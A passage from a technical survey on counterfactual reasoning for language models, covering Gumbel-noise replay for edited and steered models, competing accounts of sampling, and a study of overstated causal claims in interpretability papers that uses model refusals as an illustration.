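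For the toy network, the coordinates are X, H and Y in the actual world and X\*, H\* and Y\* in the hypothetical one, which gives 64 kernels, one for each subset of these six coordinates. When X, H and X\* are set to 1 and H\* is set to 3, Y must be 1 with probability 0.731 and Y\* must be 1 with probability 0.953. Every row of the table above meets these requirements and can satisfy all three axioms, so the modeller has to choose how Y and Y\* are paired.

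A structural causal model fixes the pairing because it uses the same noise values in both worlds. *Counterfactual Spaces* shows how to turn any such model into a counterfactual causal space, and the toy network with a single threshold then gives 0.824. However, the network with two thresholds is also a structural causal model, so the pairing still has to be chosen, now through the equation for Y.

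The new framework can also express questions that standard structural models leave out. *Counterfactual Spaces* gives an example, with invented figures, of a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. The student would have passed with probability 0.24 if someone had forced them to attend, and with probability 0.20 if they had chosen to attend. The second case involves no intervention in either world.

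If the prompt varies and we steer the hypothetical run by acting on U = {X\*, H\*}, the new axiom makes that run's prompt independent of the actual one. With the usual mix of prompts, the two runs then have different prompts 18% of the time, and in those cases we are comparing answers to different questions. Setting the added amount D\* to 2 instead, as in the earlier encoding, avoids this because X\* can stay equal to X.

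Dawid, who proposed regime indicators, has argued that data cannot confirm counterfactuals, so we should not develop a theory of them. *Counterfactual Spaces* concedes that nobody can validate a counterfactual in the real world without assumptions, but defends developing a theory because counterfactual thinking is so basic to human reasoning.

### Replaying a model's random choices

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, choose one pairing for language models and use it to study edited and steered models. They write each step of text generation as

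next token = the token v with the largest ℓ_v + g_v,

where ℓ_v is the logit of token v and g_v is independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, for which P(g ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). This rule, called the Gumbel-max trick, selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and their noise values are 0.1, 1.5 and 0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.5 and 0.3, so the model writes the second token. If steering raises the first logit by 0.2, the second token still wins, but if it raises the first logit by 1, the first token wins.

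Once the noise is fixed, everything else is deterministic, so a changed model produces exactly one counterfactual text. With only two possible outputs, as in the toy network, this method is equivalent to using the same threshold in both runs and gives 0.824.

For a text that already exists, nobody knows the noise, but one can draw noise values that would have produced it:

1. For each position, draw a total for the token that actually appeared, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(ℓ_v).
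2. Draw totals for all the other tokens, with each one kept below the first.
3. Subtract the logits, which leaves the noise.

Running the changed model with noise that fits the original text gives a counterfactual version of that text. Many noise values fit the original, so repeating the procedure can give different versions.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects. They edited single facts in GPT2-XL with MEMIT, which makes a small change to the weights. One edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand. They also steered models towards honesty and from male towards female biographies, and compared Llama 3 8B with its instruction-tuned version. For each comparison, the original model continued the openings of 500 random Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens, and the changed model produced the counterfactual versions.

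Few of these sentences were related to the changes, so a precise intervention should have left most of them unchanged. Even the factual edits, the most precise of the interventions, gave a normalised edit distance of 10% to 15% between the two versions. Instruction tuning turned a sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter into one about an Egyptian squash player.

Replaying the noise gives this measurement a clear baseline, because an unchanged model would reproduce every sentence exactly. The distances are still hard to interpret as sizes of side effects, because they depend partly on how early the first token changes. After that change, the model computes every later token from a different text.

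In a second experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues took 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. In the counterfactual versions, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details sometimes changed too, as in one sentence where the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. This could be a side effect of the edit or come from the model's existing associations with Rome. The percentages also depend on the pairing, because replaying the noise makes the original token more likely to recur. Fresh sampling might have produced Rome more often.

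### Is the choice of noise justified?

Other ways of sampling give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), which studies changes to prompts, likewise points out that we cannot determine which token the sampler would have picked without a model of how it picks each one.

Consider the earlier dart-throwing picture of sampling. Suppose a model writes "red" or "green" with probability 0.4 each and "blue" with probability 0.2. An edit raises "blue" to 0.4 and lowers the other two to 0.3 each. The original model wrote "green". We can keep the dart where it landed and redraw the pieces of the segment, but the edited model's answer then depends on the order of the pieces.

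| Method | Stays green | Becomes red | Becomes blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dart, order blue, red, green | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Same dart, order red, blue, green | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Same dart, order red, green, blue | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Same Gumbel noise | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fresh noise | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The first row is especially odd because an edit that favours "blue" turns "green" into "red". *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) introduced a condition called counterfactual stability, which excludes such results. Under this condition, one outcome may change into another only if the intervention multiplies the second outcome's probability by a larger factor than the first's. Here the edit multiplies the probabilities of "red" and "green" by the same factor, 0.75, so neither may turn into the other. Gumbel noise always satisfies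 this condition and does not depend on the order of the tokens. However, later work found other stable mechanisms, so stability alone does not single out Gumbel noise.

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore add an argument from choice theory. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled a choice as picking the option with the highest noisy score. If a sampler chooses this way among more than two tokens, adding independent noise from the same distribution to each token's score, only Gumbel noise gives the softmax probabilities. But we cannot infer from the probabilities that a sampler works this way, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe their use of Thurstone as mainly an appeal to precedent.

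Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects shared noise as a general account. On a literal reading, a language model runs on a deterministic machine with a pseudo-random number generator, and the counterfactual depends on that program. Beckers prefers an idealised reading, in which each token is drawn at random and the draw has no hidden cause. To find out what the model might have written for another prompt, one then only needs to run it on that prompt, without considering the original answer. This method works for commercial models whose samplers are secret, and it agrees with the Gumbel method when the temperature is 0 and nothing is random.

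Beckers applies this account to changed prompts and leaves changed parameters for later work. Extending it to the steered toy network gives a probability of 0.953 that the output would have been 1. The account gives awkward results for very small changes. If the activation stays at 1, the output stays at the observed 0, but if steering raises the activation to 1.001, the output is drawn afresh and is 1 with probability 0.731. With a shared threshold, the same change makes the output 1 with probability 0.0007, which fits the ordinary view that a negligible change should seldom matter.

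But that idea is a preference about counterfactuals, not a fact about the model. Beckers argues that a bias towards similar outputs suits only some purposes. To explain an answer, for instance, researchers look for a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different answer, and the bias makes such changes harder to find.

The choice of Gumbel noise is therefore a convention, and it is easiest to defend when the purpose requires similar outputs. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers the noise behind a piece of student writing, asks a language model for writing with a different score, and replays the noise to keep the new version close to the original. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses the same noise for two models to compare them. Neither use requires this way of pairing outputs to be the true one. Sharing noise does not change the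 average difference, but it can make the estimate more precise. In the toy network with prompt 1, estimating the effect of steering to a given precision takes about 29% fewer pairs of runs with a shared threshold than with independent noise.

### Claims that go beyond the experiments

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make claims that need stronger causal evidence than their experiments provide. They use Pearl's three levels of causal question, which are association, intervention and counterfactual, and illustrate them with refusals:

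- A classifier that predicts refusals from activations shows that the two are associated. It does not show that the model uses those activations to decide whether to refuse.
- Changing the activations and observing more refusals shows that the intervention works on the tested prompts. It does not show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the change will stop new attacks.
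- For a particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards, asking which change would have caused a refusal is a counterfactual question.

They find similar gaps in common methods. Activation patching can show that changing some components is enough to change the output, but researchers often then call those components "the mechanism", although other components might have the same effect. Sparse autoencoders have the ambiguity described earlier, since different sets of features can reconstruct activations equally well. A steering vector may reliably make a model more honest without matching any variable that the model uses for honesty.

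To estimate how common the problem is, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level of the method behind each claim with the level the claim's wording suggests. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording that was too strong for the method. The gap was one level for 41.1% of claims and two levels for 12.4%. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

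This figure depends heavily on how one reads a few words. Joshi and colleagues counted words such as "encodes", and the definite article in "the circuit", as counterfactual claims, and did not lower the level for a hedge such as "may encode". Treating some of these phrases as convention reduces the share to 47.0%. A language model made the first classifications, and seven models that repeated them agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could take the wording, not whether the findings were wrong.

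Some claims placed on the counterfactual level can be tested with more interventions alone. For example, the earlier test of whether all of the prompt's influence passes through H uses only kernels and does not depend on what would have happened in any past run.

Their account also makes counterfactuals about a model's internals seem harder than they are. In one example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have written if one layer's activation had come from a sentence about the Colosseum. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching alone cannot answer this, because it lacks a structural model and an account of the hidden factors behind the original run. But the network's own program is a structural model, and with the prompt and weights fixed, there are no hidden factors until a token is sampled. Copying the activation and rerunning the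 later layers therefore gives exactly the logits that the model would have computed. If the model always writes the most likely token, those logits also determine what it would have written.

When the model samples its answers, the pairing matters again. Suppose the model complied with a harmful prompt in the run under investigation, and a change to the activations raises the probability of refusing that prompt from 0.1 to 0.6. The probability that the change would have made the model refuse in that run is between 0.56 and 0.67. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the noise.
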